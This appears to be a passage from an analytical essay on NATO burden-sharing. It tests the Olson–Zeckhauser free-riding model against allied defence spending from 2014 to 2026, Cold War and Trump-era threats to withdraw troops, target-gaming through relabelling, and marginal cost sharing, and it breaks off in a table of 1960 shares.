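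After Crimea, Latvia and Lithuania responded most strongly. By 2021 Latvia had gone from 0.97% of GDP to 2.16% and Lithuania from 0.88% to 1.95%, while Germany had gone only from 1.16% to 1.43% and Spain from 0.92% to 1.02%. (Greece's percentage rose even more, but almost entirely in 2020 and 2021, and for reasons that had little to do with Crimea.)

Allies raised their spending in the same order after 2022. In 2023 real spending rose by 48% in Poland and Denmark and by 35% in Estonia, but by only 5% in Spain, and it fell slightly in Italy and Portugal. The big increases further west came in 2025, when Belgium spent 58% more, Spain 45%, Canada 41% and Italy 33%. Fear of Russia alone is a poor explanation for the three-year delay. By 2025 Donald Trump was back in office and demanding that allies pay more.

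### Which figures to trust

Mark Rutte claimed in his annual report of March 2026 that every ally had reported spending at least 2% of GDP in 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) reported that, according to the July tables, three allies had missed the target. Czechia had spent 1.86% instead of 2.01%, Slovenia 1.57% instead of 2.04%, and Albania 1.48% instead of 2.00%.

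According to ICDS, the revised figures are based on official spending data, while the earlier ones were based on plans. The National (2026) says NATO had reportedly asked the three governments to resubmit parts of their data. DW listed ten allies, including these three, whose original figures for 2025 were between 2.00% and 2.05%. With so many figures just above the 2% target, some governments probably chose what to count, or when to pay for it, in order to meet the target.

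Norway's figures are misleading for a different reason. Between 2020 and 2022 its defence budget grew by 23% in kroner but shrank by 20% in the constant prices used by NATO (2025). The price of Norwegian gas had risen sharply, and NATO seems to adjust for prices across the whole economy, including gas that the army doesn't buy. Part of Norway's rise from 1.46% of GDP in 2022 to 3.20% in 2025 therefore came from this price effect fading rather than from higher spending.

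The tables also leave out weapons that a member gives directly to Ukraine. NATO counts help for a partner country only if it goes through certain trust funds that the alliance manages. If an ally arms Ukraine because it thinks that is the best way to weaken the Russian army, little of that spending appears in the tables.

### Small economies at the top

In 2026 Lithuania expects to spend 5.33% of its GDP on core defence, Estonia 5.11%, Latvia 4.92% and Poland 4.68%. Greece, at 3.65%, is the only other member above the 3.5% that members are supposed to reach by 2035. The three Baltic states have some of the smallest economies in NATO. Of the 31 allies with armed forces, Lithuania had the 24th-largest economy in 2025, Latvia the 27th and Estonia the 28th.

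Although these burdens are heavy, the three countries together spent only $5.6 billion in 2025, about 0.4% of the alliance's total. Lithuania spent 4% of its GDP that year, or $1,019 per person, while Luxembourg spent barely more than 2% of its GDP, or $1,750 per person.

NATO doesn't publish a correlation between size and burden, so the coefficients below are new calculations from its tables, using the Spearman formula from Olson and Zeckhauser's 1966 test. They again exclude Iceland, which leaves 27 allies in 2014 and 31 in the later years. The 2025 column uses the March figures with the July corrections for Czechia, Slovenia and Albania.

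| Allies included | 2014 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Without the United States | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Without the states bordering Russia | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Without either | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The states bordering Russia are Norway, Poland and the Baltic three, plus Finland once it had joined. (Poland and Lithuania border Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave.)

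Across the whole alliance, the size of an ally's economy is now almost unrelated to its burden. Without Russia's neighbours, a weak link remains and may be slightly stronger than in 2014. Of the twelve coefficients, only the 0.37 for 2024 would pass the one-tailed test that Olson and Zeckhauser used, and none would pass a two-tailed test. A difference of a few hundredths of a point can also move a country several places in the 2025 ranking, because ten allies reported between 2.00% and 2.10%.

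Distance from Russia now separates high spenders from low spenders much better than size does. In 2014 the six allies that border Russia (counting Finland, which had not yet joined NATO) spent an average of 1.4% of GDP on defence, and the other European allies and Canada averaged 1.3%. By 2025 the averages were 3.6% and 2.2%.

Lithuania and Slovenia are nearly a controlled comparison. Lithuania's economy was about 5% larger than Slovenia's in 2014 and about 10% larger in 2025. Slovenia spent slightly more on defence in 2014, 0.98% of GDP against Lithuania's 0.88%, but in 2026 NATO expects Slovenia to spend 1.61% and Lithuania 5.33%. Slovenia's new government has said it plans to exceed 2%, but that would still be well under half of Lithuania's share of GDP. Economic size can't explain this gap, and neither can income per head, since Slovenes are somewhat richer.

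Plümper and Neumayer found a similar, earlier pattern for closeness to the Warsaw Pact. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's estimates account for distance from Russia but stop in 2021, before the steep rise in spending.

Being near the fighting does not always lead a country to spend more, however. Romania has a long border with Ukraine, but its real spending fell by 1.5% in 2022 and by another 6% in 2023. It expects to spend 2.43% of GDP in 2026, around the middle of the alliance, according to Mediafax's *Estimări NATO* (2026). Hungary and Slovakia also border Ukraine, and both spent less than 2.1% in 2025. Spending seems to depend on whether a government thinks its own territory could be attacked next, and governments the same distance from the front can disagree about that.

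### Did anyone hold back?

CSIS found that between 2022 and 2025 every ally except Greece raised its defence spending faster than inflation. Greece is a poor example of free-riding, because weapons purchases had temporarily raised its budget. Equipment's share of Greek defence spending rose from 11% in 2020 to 42% in 2022, then fell.

Finland and Sweden offer a better test because they gained their allies suddenly, Finland in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. A country inclined to free-ride should have slowed its build-up on joining. From 2022 to 2025 Finland's spending rose by 69% and Sweden's by 72%. In the Baltic states, which had been members since 2004, spending rose by 56% in Estonia, 66% in Latvia and 73% in Lithuania. There is no sign in these figures that joining slowed Finland's or Sweden's build-up.

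This is probably the best evidence for Olson and Zeckhauser's exception, but not conclusive. Both countries applied to join in 2022 and had good reason to look like useful allies. Budgets also react slowly. CEPA attributes Finland's increase in 2025 mainly to new fighter jets, and a government usually orders jets years before it pays for them.

Mild free-riding would not be visible in the spending figures anyway. The alliance's total spending rose by 23% between 2022 and 2025. By Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's long-run estimates, a rise of that size by the other allies would eventually lower a country's own spending by about 5–7%, or by more if its closest neighbours were arming fastest. A reduction that small would be impossible to detect within Lithuania's 73% increase.

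A more basic difficulty is that a threatened country will spend more whether or not defence is a superior good. In the two-ally example without private benefits, the small country buys more when it doubles the weight it gives to defence, but it still cuts its purchases by 0.8 units for every unit its ally adds. Rising budgets on the eastern border show that danger raises spending, as nearly every theory predicts, but the exception also requires that help from allies makes no difference to how much a country spends.

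The figures for 2025 and 2026 are especially hard to use for this purpose because the allies' confidence in American help was also changing. If Lithuania is spending more partly because it no longer trusts the United States to defend it, then it is replacing spill-in that it expects to lose, which is free-riding in reverse. A country for which defence was superior in the strict sense would have made the same effort all along.

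The two years before Trump's return give clearer evidence. Between 2022 and 2024, American spending rose by 9%, while Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland raised theirs by between 30% and 76%, so they were certainly not replacing lost American money. But they were also more afraid than before, and there is no way to know how much they would have spent if they had been equally afraid and the American budget had stayed flat.

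The model also predicts that when a small frontline ally arms, a large ally further away will spend less, but this doesn't fit the record well. In the example, doubling the small ally's weight on defence makes the large one cut its purchases from 10 units to 3.6. With private benefits included, and their weights doubled too, the cut is smaller, from 8.75 to about 7.65. The United States instead spent 7.5% more in 2025 than in 2022. It had other reasons to spend, including China, so it may still have spent less than it would have if its frontline allies had not armed, but the larger of the two predicted cuts looks implausible.

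### Fear of Russia, or a border to hold?

Olson and Zeckhauser expected larger economies to bear heavier burdens, but this pattern did not hold across the alliance as a whole in 2025, so one could conclude that the theory is refuted.

They could answer that their "larger" ally is the one that values defence more, so the Baltic states have become "large" by being afraid.

The arithmetic doesn't work for countries this small. In the original model, an ally buys some defence only if the total it wants exceeds what the others already provide. In 2025 Lithuania had a GDP of $73 billion, and the other allies spent about $1,410 billion on defence. If w is the share of its income that Lithuania would spend on defence if it were alone, it contributes only if

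w × (73 + 1,410) > 1,410

which means that w has to be more than 0.95. No government wants to spend 95% of national income on its army. Fear can't rescue the original model unless Lithuania gets something from its own forces that American spending doesn't provide.

The model with private benefits does better, but fear has to raise the value that a tiny ally places on its own forces. Such an ally buys forces only for their private value in this model, so raising the weight on total defence would have almost no effect. For Lithuania's spending to rise from 0.88% of GDP in 2014 to 5.33% in 2026, the weight on its own forces, relative to private consumption, has to rise more than sixfold.

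So the Baltic budgets make sense if the good NATO provides has changed from deterrence, which all members share, to the defence of particular territory. In 1966 Olson and Zeckhauser could still treat the defence of land as a minor exception, but NATO now describes its aim as being able to "defend every inch of Allied territory".

The comparison with the 1960s supports this explanation. In 1964 a dangerous neighbour was not enough to produce a heavy burden. As a percentage of national income, West Germany's defence spending was 61% of the American figure and Norway's was 43%. In 2026 Poland's is 148% and Lithuania's is 168%. The West Germans were hardly less exposed than the Poles are now, but NATO was then still relying on massive retaliation.

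The frontline states' purchases support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Poland had 99,000 military personnel in 2014 and 253,000 in 2025. That increase is larger than the net increase for the European allies and Canada combined, even though Finland and Sweden joined in the meantime. Some of it may reflect a change in who counts as military, since the Polish figure jumped by 50,000 in 2021 alone. Britain's military personnel fell from 169,000 to 126,000 between 2014 and 2025.

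Spending on equipment has grown even faster. According to *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты* (2026), from the Russian news site The Insider, equipment will take 56% of Poland's defence budget in 2026, up from 19% in 2014. Its share has risen from 14% to 48% in Lithuania and from 8% to 40% in Latvia. George and Sandler had found the most free-riding in this category, but these three governments evidently don't regard American equipment as a replacement for their own. NATO's categories don't show much more, because they don't distinguish a minefield that protects one Lithuanian valley from a long-range missile that would discourage Moscow from attacking anyone.

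Governments that arm to defend their own territory may also encourage one another to do so. In October 2025 SpaceWar, a defence news site, quoted Lithuania's prime minister as saying that her country was "moving at the same pace as our neighbours and strategic partners". Under the original model, Lithuania would have spent less on its own forces as its neighbours added brigades.

The objection from the chapter on private benefits, that one can always find a private motive once the budget is known, also applies here. It has less force because the allies bordering Russia could be identified before 2014, and Lithuania and Slovenia started from almost the same percentage.

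A better objection is that border defence explains only a small part of the new money. The European allies and Canada, counting Finland and Sweden in both years, spent about $188 billion more in 2025 than in 2022. The six allies that border Russia supplied about 17% of the increase, though they have only 7% of the combined GDP. The rest came from allies with no Russian border, including more than $40 billion from Germany alone. Germany may be paying for shared deterrence, or for its own defence as far forward as possible. Either way, several countries still share much of what NATO produces.

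Denmark is a mixed case. It spent 3.3% of GDP in 2025, almost exactly the percentage of national income it spent in 1964. It has no land border with Russia, but CEPA reports that it plans to spend 27.4 billion kroner on its military presence in the Arctic and on 16 more F-35 fighters. Greenland belongs to the Danish kingdom, and Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) lists American overtures towards the island among the causes of friction within the alliance. Some of Denmark's spending may therefore be for a purpose that the United States doesn't share.

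### Far from Russia: Spain and Canada

Spain's economy is more than twice the size of Poland's, but in 2025 the two countries spent almost the same amount on defence, $33.9 billion and $33.3 billion. Spain is among the European allies farthest from the Russian army. It obtained an exemption from the 3.5% target and has ruled out spending more than 2.1% of GDP.

That may be free-riding, but Spain would probably spend less than Poland even if neither had allies, because it has less to fear. Its real spending rose by 26% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, while most other allies were also spending more, so at least it was not responding to their increases with cuts.

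Public finances are another possible reason for the gap between east and west. The National reports that Germany and many Nordic and eastern countries had room in their budgets to raise defence spending quickly, while Britain, France, Italy and Spain are struggling to find the money. Germany exempted defence from its constitutional limit on borrowing and plans to spend more than €200 billion a year by 2030. The allies with strained budgets are mostly the ones far from Russia, so a simple comparison of spending can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of strained budgets.

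Canada fits the theory of free-riding better than Spain does. The United States could hardly allow an enemy to establish itself in a neighbouring country, so it would protect Canada with or without a treaty. Canada spent 1.01% of GDP on defence in 2014 and only 1.18% in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. In 2025 it reported 2.00%, although the Russian army was no closer to Canada.

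## Pledges, pressure and threats to withdraw protection

Canada's defence spending reached 2% of GDP in 2025, probably more because of American pressure than the threat from Russia. Olson and Zeckhauser would not have expected that, since they thought a large ally can't credibly threaten to abandon a small one when the common enemy would gain by it. American politicians have made such threats since the 1950s anyway, so this view can be checked against the record.

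### Small threats are easier to believe

Olson and Zeckhauser were thinking of complete abandonment, but most real threats have been to move a division or two. The size of the cut matters a great deal even in their own model. In the first two-ally example, the large ally buys 10 units of defence and the small one buys none. If the large ally cuts to 5 and the small one does nothing, the large ally's loss is equivalent to about 2 units of private consumption. If it cuts only to 9, its loss is equivalent to 0.06 units, because the tenth unit was barely worth its price. The small ally loses the equivalent of 0.58 units, about ten times as much, and would give up to that amount to prevent the cut.

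The large ally can also threaten to remove some parts of the defence more easily than others. The United States can hardly exclude one ally from nuclear deterrence, but it can easily move a brigade elsewhere. If NATO now provides less shared deterrence and more defence of particular territory, the United States can usefully threaten to withdraw more of its protection.

A large ally may also want to withdraw for reasons of its own, such as a war elsewhere. Everyone will then believe its threat to withdraw, but the threat won't help it bargain, because the other allies have no reason to pay to prevent a withdrawal that will happen anyway.

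### What Cold War threats achieved

| Dispute | Demand | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon force goals, 1952 | 96 divisions, including reserves, by 1954 | None; Washington offered military aid | NATO dropped the timetable within about a year |
| European army, 1953–54 | French ratification of the treaty | An "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy | France rejected the treaty and American troops stayed |
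| Offset payments, 1961–76 | German purchases to balance the dollars that American troops spent in Germany | Fewer troops | Germany bought arms, then bonds; some troops left |
| Mansfield amendments, 1971–73 | More European effort | Halving the American force of about 300,000 | A European programme worth about $1 billion; no large withdrawal |
| 3% pledge, 1977–78 | Real budget growth of about 3% a year | None at first | Most European members fell short in most years |
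| Nunn amendment, 1984 | 3% growth, or better ammunition stocks and airfields | Withdrawing up to 90,000 troops | The Senate rejected it; the allies agreed to pay more for airfields and other facilities |

The dispute over the European army is the closest thing to a test of whether the United States would abandon its allies. Washington wanted West German soldiers to help fill the gap between the Lisbon goals and the forces NATO had, and France had proposed putting them in a common European army. In December 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, warned that the United States would have to reconsider its whole policy if the plan failed. The French parliament voted it down the following August. The United States kept its troops in Europe, which fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory well, and in 1955 West Germany joined NATO with an army of its own.

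American soldiers in West Germany spent dollars that foreign central banks could exchange for American gold, and by 1961 Washington was worried about running short of gold. West Germany agreed to offset this spending by buying American weapons of roughly equal value. When Chancellor Ludwig Erhard asked for relief from this commitment in September 1966, President Lyndon Johnson refused, and Erhard's coalition collapsed within weeks, partly over the budget. In 1967 the German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for gold and bought $500 million of American government bonds. The United States moved about 35,000 troops home and promised to fly them back in a crisis.

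In this case the threat was small, Washington had a real motive to carry it out because it was losing gold, and no ally felt more exposed than West Germany. But the payments solved an American currency problem, and they added to NATO's defence only if West Germany would otherwise have bought fewer or worse weapons.

Mike Mansfield, who led the Democrats in the Senate, wanted the troops home, so he was not bluffing, but he lacked the votes. In May 1971 the Senate rejected his amendment by 61 to 36, a few days after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had offered talks on reducing forces in Europe. Opponents could now argue that Mansfield would be giving Moscow a withdrawal for which it might otherwise have to make concessions. That argument is close to Olson and Zeckhauser's reason for doubting such threats. In 1973 a milder version of the amendment passed and then failed on a second vote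 the same day.

Sam Nunn, a senator who supported NATO, designed his threat more carefully. He argued that American reinforcements would be little use if the allies ran out of ammunition after a few days, and his amendment would have let them avoid the cuts by fixing that problem, even if they missed the 3% target. The Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 41. Later that year the allies agreed to a much larger fund for airfields and other shared facilities. They may have been planning some of this already, but the threat may still have worried them, since the vote was close and Nunn could try again.

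The major withdrawal came after 1990, when the United States cut its forces in Europe from over 300,000 to about 100,000 in roughly five years. It did so because the Soviet Union had collapsed and leaving had become less risky, not because the allies had become worse at paying their share.

### From Wales to The Hague

NATO's defence ministers first agreed on a 2% guideline in 2006, but it had little visible effect for eight years. National leaders adopted it at the Wales summit in September 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They said only that members below 2% would "aim to move towards" it within a decade. By CSIS's count, three members met the guideline in 2014 and seven in 2022.

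The threats came from the Trump administration. In February 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, told the allies that America might "moderate its commitment" if they did not do more. In 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would remove nearly 12,000 troops from Germany, which Trump had called delinquent. It planned to move some to Belgium and Italy, which both spent a smaller share of GDP on defence than Germany. Congress obstructed the plan and President Biden cancelled it.

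In 1971 and 1984 senators wanted to threaten withdrawal and the president resisted. Those roles had reversed by 2020 and remain reversed. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces review of US troops in Europe, scorns some allies* (2026), Congress has set a legal minimum for the number of American troops in Europe. An ally can therefore cite opposition from the other branch of government, as well as the enemy, as a reason to doubt an American threat.

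At the 2025 summit in The Hague, members set much higher targets. By 2035 they are supposed to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on core defence and to count up to another 1.5% for wider security. They must also submit annual plans, which the Wales pledge did not require, showing what NATO calls "a credible, incremental path" to the core target. They will review the arrangement in 2029.

On his way to the summit, Trump said that his commitment to Article 5 "depends on your definition", according to Associated Press' *Trump says commitment to NATO mutual defense guarantee ‘depends on your definition’* (2025). The next day, Breaking Defense reported, he said of the allies, "We're with them all the way." Diplomats had settled the text of the pledge several days earlier, so the Article 5 remark can't have produced it, though months of similar remarks may have.

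Spain held out, and its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said it could supply the forces NATO asked for by spending 2.1% of GDP. Rutte agreed in writing that Spain could decide how to supply them, although he maintained that it would need to spend 3.5%. Trump threatened to make Spain pay "twice as much" in a trade deal. The credibility of that threat was also doubtful, because the European Union negotiates tariffs for all its members together.

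### 2026: the cuts came first

In February 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, presented what he called "NATO 3.0", in which Europe takes the lead in its own conventional defence. Washington Examiner's *Elbridge Colby calls for ‘NATO 3.0’ at defense summit* (2026) reports that he wanted the alliance to be ready for attacks on several fronts at once, and that he made defending the Western Hemisphere the first priority for the United States. Both aims are reasons to move American forces, however much Europe spends.

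Washington began moving forces before it had finished negotiating. Ronald (2026), in *Hegseth announces review of US forces in Europe and again criticizes NATO*, reports that in May the Pentagon announced the withdrawal of about 5,000 troops from Germany and cancelled the deployment there of a battalion armed with long-range rockets and missiles. It also reduced the forces it had pledged to NATO for a crisis. These cuts included fighter jets and half of the large drones, leaving 12.

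The reductions did not extend to the nuclear deterrent, the most widely shared part of the defence. ABC News' *Pentagon chief lashes out at NATO allies* (2026) reports that the United States did not intend to withdraw its nuclear weapons from Europe, and that NATO's nuclear planning group issued its first statement in 19 years to emphasise this.

Belgium responded by offering F-16 fighters and drones to fill part of the gap. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said Europeans could replace much of what they were losing but needed time, especially for weapons that strike deep behind the front. Military Times also quotes Rutte's reassurance that the pledges are only "a planning tool" and that in a war every ally, including the United States, would do all it could. If he is right, the cuts change less than they appear to, and the threat behind them is also weaker.

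In a speech on 18 June, Hegseth complained of "free riding" and turned the cuts into a continuing threat. He announced a review of American troops and bases in Europe, lasting up to six months, which "some countries will fail". Besides complaining about money, he was angry that allies had refused to let the United States use bases and airspace for its war with Iran. Rachel Ellehuus, who heads the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called this "protection racket framing" and argued that it signals to adversaries that America's commitments have a price (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*).

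The Ankara summit in July repeated the pattern of The Hague. On 3 July, CNA's *Trump says 'ridiculous' for US to maintain current support for NATO* (2026) reported Trump's view that the existing level of American support made no sense. *At NATO summit, Trump pressures allies on loyalty, defense spending and Greenland*, by Schifrin, Vela and Kopelev, reports that he complained again in Ankara about European defence spending and the Iran war. On 8 July he called the summit "very successful", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026).

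In August Colby met NATO's ambassadors in Brussels. Washington had sent them a questionnaire, according to Antena 3's *De ce le cere Pentagonul europenilor să se înarmeze mai repede*, which relays a Financial Times report. Washington asked whether their governments had restricted American access to bases, whether they bought American weapons and whether they had publicly supported Trump's foreign policy. Only the question about weapons has much to do with burden-sharing, and a European missile would defend Europe just as well as an American one.

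Washington's choice of favoured allies was equally confusing. Since June, Colby has been meeting the Bergen group of Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland, Germany and the Netherlands, which he described as allies that were quickly meeting their commitments. Gândul's *SUA exclud Marea Britanie și Franța de la o reuniune cheie NATO*, citing Politico, reports that Britain, France and the Baltic states were not invited to the November meeting in Poland. One official from an excluded country said their country was doing everything Washington had asked and was still trying to work out the criteria.

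The American Conservative's *A Better Way Than Bossing Europe* quotes Colby as saying that the idea is "to pull the whole alliance along". But two of the three Baltic states spend a larger share of GDP on core defence than anyone else in NATO. Antena 3's *Trump împarte NATO în aliați buni și răi* cites NATO sources who say that Colby had asked Baltic officials in August to sound less confrontational about Russia. Germany belongs to the circle, yet Trump had threatened it with further troop cuts after its chancellor said that Iran was humiliating the United States. If a Baltic state can spend 5% of GDP on defence and still be left out of the circle, and Germany can be threatened with troop cuts over a remark about Iran, a government has less reason to think that higher spending will protect it.

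On 2 December a reporter asked Trump whether he was committed to defending NATO members under Article 5. He replied, "They know what has to happen," and then talked about how much he had raised their spending. ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026) contrasts this answer with a telephone call three days earlier in which, according to the Polish president's office, Trump had confirmed his commitment to the article. A few hours before Trump's answer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called NATO stronger than ever. Realitatea's *Donald Trump evită să garanteze că SUA vor apăra aliații NATO* notes that Rubio had also warned that day that the war in Ukraine might spread.

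Doubt of this kind may keep allied budgets rising, but an ally can lose more expected help than it adds in defence of its own. In the two-ally example with private benefits, the small ally buys 3.3 units of defence and counts on 8.75 from the large one. If it comes to think there is only an even chance of help, and treats this as half the amount, it raises its own purchases to about 3.8 units. That adds roughly half a unit, while the help it counts on falls by more than four. Thirty allies each adding a little would make up more of the loss than one, and the lost units still exist if the United States would in fact fight. But deterrence depends on whether the enemy believes it would, and the enemy hears the same answers as the allies.

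### When pressure works

In *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023), the political scientist Brian Blankenship examines why American pressure on allies sometimes succeeds, sometimes fails and sometimes never begins. He argues that the United States wants its allies to pay more but also wants to keep its influence over them, and an ally with strong forces of its own has less need to follow American wishes. How hard Washington pushes therefore depends on how strong the ally could become, how dangerous the common enemy is and how short of resources the United States feels.

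Blankenship thinks pressure works best when the United States combines threats of abandonment with assurances of protection. An ally must believe that it could lose American help but can keep that help by paying. This fits the offset dispute well. It gives less reason for optimism about 2026, because Washington has issued plenty of threats but has not made clear what an ally must do to keep American protection.

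His dilemma also explains why Washington may prefer a Europe that depends on it, at least while dependence brings obedience. Olson and Zeckhauser's model leaves this out. In the model, the large ally always gains when the small one contributes more. The questionnaire suggests that the Trump administration wants European armies that can manage without American troops and European governments that support American foreign policy, but it may find it difficult to get both.

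Public shaming may damage an ally's prestige, but unlike a threat to withdraw protection, it doesn't affect the ally's security guarantee. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Jordan Becker, Sarah Kreps, Paul Poast and Rochelle Terman were sceptical that a president's public criticism of allies makes them spend more. The effect is hard to measure with a simple comparison because presidents criticise the countries that spend least. Those countries have the most room to catch up, so their budgets may rise fastest even if the criticism has no effect. Criticism may also lead a government to drop an increase it had already planned, because it doesn't want voters to think it takes orders from Washington.

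Britain is a small recent example of the limits of pressure on allies. In August Colby told reporters that he hoped to see more from countries such as the United Kingdom. The American Conservative reports that in October the British government, facing a budget gap of about $47 billion, announced cuts of about $2.7 billion to front-line army equipment. Governments also face pressure from bond markets, which can raise their borrowing costs.

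### Russia or Washington?

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, has often credited Trump with higher European spending. In February, standing beside Colby, he praised Trump's and Hegseth's leadership and pointed to Germany's plan to spend €152 billion in 2029, double the 2021 amount (NATO, 2026). His praise is weak evidence that Trump caused the increase, because keeping Trump friendly is part of Rutte's job. Cook points out that European leaders have been working through much the same list of priorities since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even Colby, in *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, shares the credit between Trump and "key European leaders".

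The timing of spending increases is a better guide than tributes to the effect of Trump's pressure. Spending by the European allies and Canada grew by about 3.5% a year between 2014 and 2017, before his complaints could have had much effect on budgets. It grew by about 3.7% a year over the next five years, and Trump was in office for most of them. So his first term made little visible difference to the pace. The pace rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, while Biden was president.

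Between 2014 and 2025 their annual spending rose by $295 billion, a small part of it because Finland and Sweden joined. Of this, $93 billion came by 2022, another $108 billion by 2024, and $94 billion in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. About two thirds of the rise came before Trump returned. The remaining third isn't all his doing, since Russia was still at war and governments had ordered some of the weapons years earlier. But some allies may have started preparing in 2024 for his return.

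Two German decisions suggest that each cause has mattered. In February 2022, three days after the invasion and without any prior American threat, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special defence fund of €100 billion. In March 2025, within days of Washington suspending military aid to Ukraine, the parties negotiating Germany's next government agreed to free most defence spending from the constitutional limit on debt. The recent federal election explains some of the timing, but the sudden doubt about America probably explains more, since Russia had not become more dangerous that week.

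A government can raise its defence budget because it has given in to pressure and wants to please Washington, or because it has lost confidence in Washington and wants to need it less. Both show up as higher budgets in NATO's tables, and both are American influence in some sense, but only the first is a success for coercion.

The pattern of spending also suggests whether allies were responding to Washington or to Russia. The ten allies that reported just over 2% for 2025 were probably responding to the target, and so at least partly to Washington, since a country has reason to stop at 2% if it wants to avoid criticism but not if it fears invasion. The Baltic states and Poland have spent far more than NATO had asked of them by then, which suggests they were responding to Russia. Sweden had no NATO pledge to keep when its parliament decided in 2020 to raise defence spending by about 40% over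 five years. Germany's increase, the largest in Europe, is harder to attribute to either Washington or Russia.

Researchers could better separate the effects of American pressure and the war in Ukraine if one changed while the other did not. If a lasting peace were reached, they could see how much American pressure raises spending without a war nearby. If a more reassuring American president took office while the war continued, they could see how much the war raises spending without that pressure. They could also study which weapons governments buy. Governments that want to please Washington should buy American weapons, while those that no longer trust it should prefer weapons they can use and repair without American permission. Long delivery times would make this evidence harder to interpret, because countries that need weapons quickly buy from whichever supplier has them in stock.

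Even perfect evidence might not settle how to divide the credit for higher allied spending between Trump and Putin, because a threat to withdraw protection works only on a country that thinks it needs protecting. Suppose an ally would raise its defence budget by 4 units if only Russia became more dangerous, by 1 if only Washington became less reliable, and by 10 if both happened. If both did happen, 6 of the 10 units would depend on the change in Washington and 9 would depend on the change in Russia, so Trump's supporters could fairly credit him with more than half of the increase while his critics fairly credited Putin with nearly all of it.

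### What a percentage of GDP can hide

Targets such as 2% and 3.5% of GDP measure how much governments spend on defence, which is much easier to check than the military capability they get for it. NATO's definition of defence spending includes the pensions of retired soldiers, for example, so a country that had a large army 40 years ago can meet part of its target with pensions.

The Wales summit tried to correct for this by asking members to spend at least 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment, and the Hague summit set no new target of that kind. NATO also sets capability targets, which specify the forces each member should provide. Measured against those targets, the allies looked much worse in 2026 than their budgets suggested. A diplomat who knew about the August discussions described the colour-coded national assessments as "a sea of red", according to Antena 3. Some allies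 objected that they were meeting or exceeding particular targets. Equipment such as air defence systems arrives some time after it is paid for, so some of the assessments should improve. Spain's dispute with NATO is also about the difference between spending and capability, and the way to settle it is to count the forces Spain provides.

The other weakness of a percentage target is that a government can meet it by changing what it counts. In 2015 Britain stayed above 2% by adding war pensions, payments for United Nations peacekeeping and other items it had previously left out. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in 2016 that this was within NATO's rules but undermined the government's promise of new money. Italy reached 2% in 2025 partly by similar means, including counting some coastguard spending, so its 33% real increase that year overstates what its forces gained.

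The 1.5% category makes relabelling easier still, because it covers things almost every government was already spending money on: critical infrastructure, networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. Members agreed to "allocate at least" 3.5% of GDP to core defence, but only to "account for up to" 1.5% on the rest, which a finance ministry can do without spending anything extra. In June 2025 the British government said it expected to reach 4.1% in 2027, including the full 1.5% eight years before the deadline. It was unlikely to build that much new infrastructure in two years, so much of the 1.5% was probably existing spending.

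Italian officials suggested that a planned bridge to Sicily, costing about €13.5 billion, had military value because NATO might need to move troops across it. The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, objected to members counting bridges with no strategic purpose. The distinction is difficult to draw because tanks need bridges, and strengthening one in eastern Poland may be worth more to the alliance than another battalion in Portugal. But the Sicily bridge would mostly carry civilian traffic, and Italy had wanted it for decades before anyone presented it as defence.

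The 1.5% part of the pledge, which is the easiest to meet by relabelling existing spending, equals about $370 billion for the European allies and Canada at their 2025 GDP. That is more than the roughly $290 billion it would cost them to raise core defence spending from 2.33% of the same GDP to the required 3.5%.

Nunn's 1984 amendment avoided much of this problem by setting a target of 30 days' worth of ammunition, which a government can't meet by reclassifying its coastguard. NATO's capability targets could serve the same purpose today, but NATO keeps them secret because a list of missing weapons would help Russia. Voters and newspapers therefore still argue about spending percentages.

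## Sharing the cost of each additional unit

Under a target such as 3.5% of GDP, a government still pays the whole cost of every tank it buys, while its allies get part of the benefit for free. Olson and Zeckhauser proposed marginal cost sharing, in which every member pays a fixed percentage of the cost of each additional unit of the common defence, so the government deciding whether to buy a tank would pay only part of its cost. If a member's percentage matches its share of the benefit from another unit, that member will want the alliance to buy the total amount that is best for everyone.

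### The two allies share the bill

In the two-ally example without private benefits, suppose the large ally pays two thirds of the cost of each unit and the small one pays a third. With these tastes, each country wants to spend 10% of its income on defence whatever the price, which is 10 for the large ally and 5 for the small one. The large ally therefore wants 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 units, and the small one wants 5 ÷ ⅓ = 15. Both want the same total, which is also the optimum, and each pays 10% of its income.

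The small ally would still refuse to sign, because it already gets 10 units for nothing. The allies can solve this by sharing only the cost of units beyond the 10 that the large ally buys anyway. If they split that cost in proportion to their marginal benefits, with the large ally paying 64% and the small one 36%, both want 5 more units. The small ally then pays for about 1.8 of the 15 units and the large one for 13.2, and both are better off.

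This ends the under-provision, but the large ally still pays 88% of the bill. Olson and Zeckhauser wrote that cost sharing could solve the problem of suboptimality, but claimed only that it "might also reduce" the unequal shares.

The economist Thomas Schelling had similarly suggested fixing each country's share of the alliance's total spending and leaving the total open. Each dollar that a country with a 10% share agreed to spend would then bring nine more from its allies.

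### Pipelines and depots

NATO's members already split the cost of shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, by negotiated percentages. Olson and Zeckhauser compared these shares with the members' military budgets for 1960. The percentages below come from the figures in their table.

| Ally | Share of members' income | Share of military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
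| United States | 63.0 | 74.2 | 37.0 |
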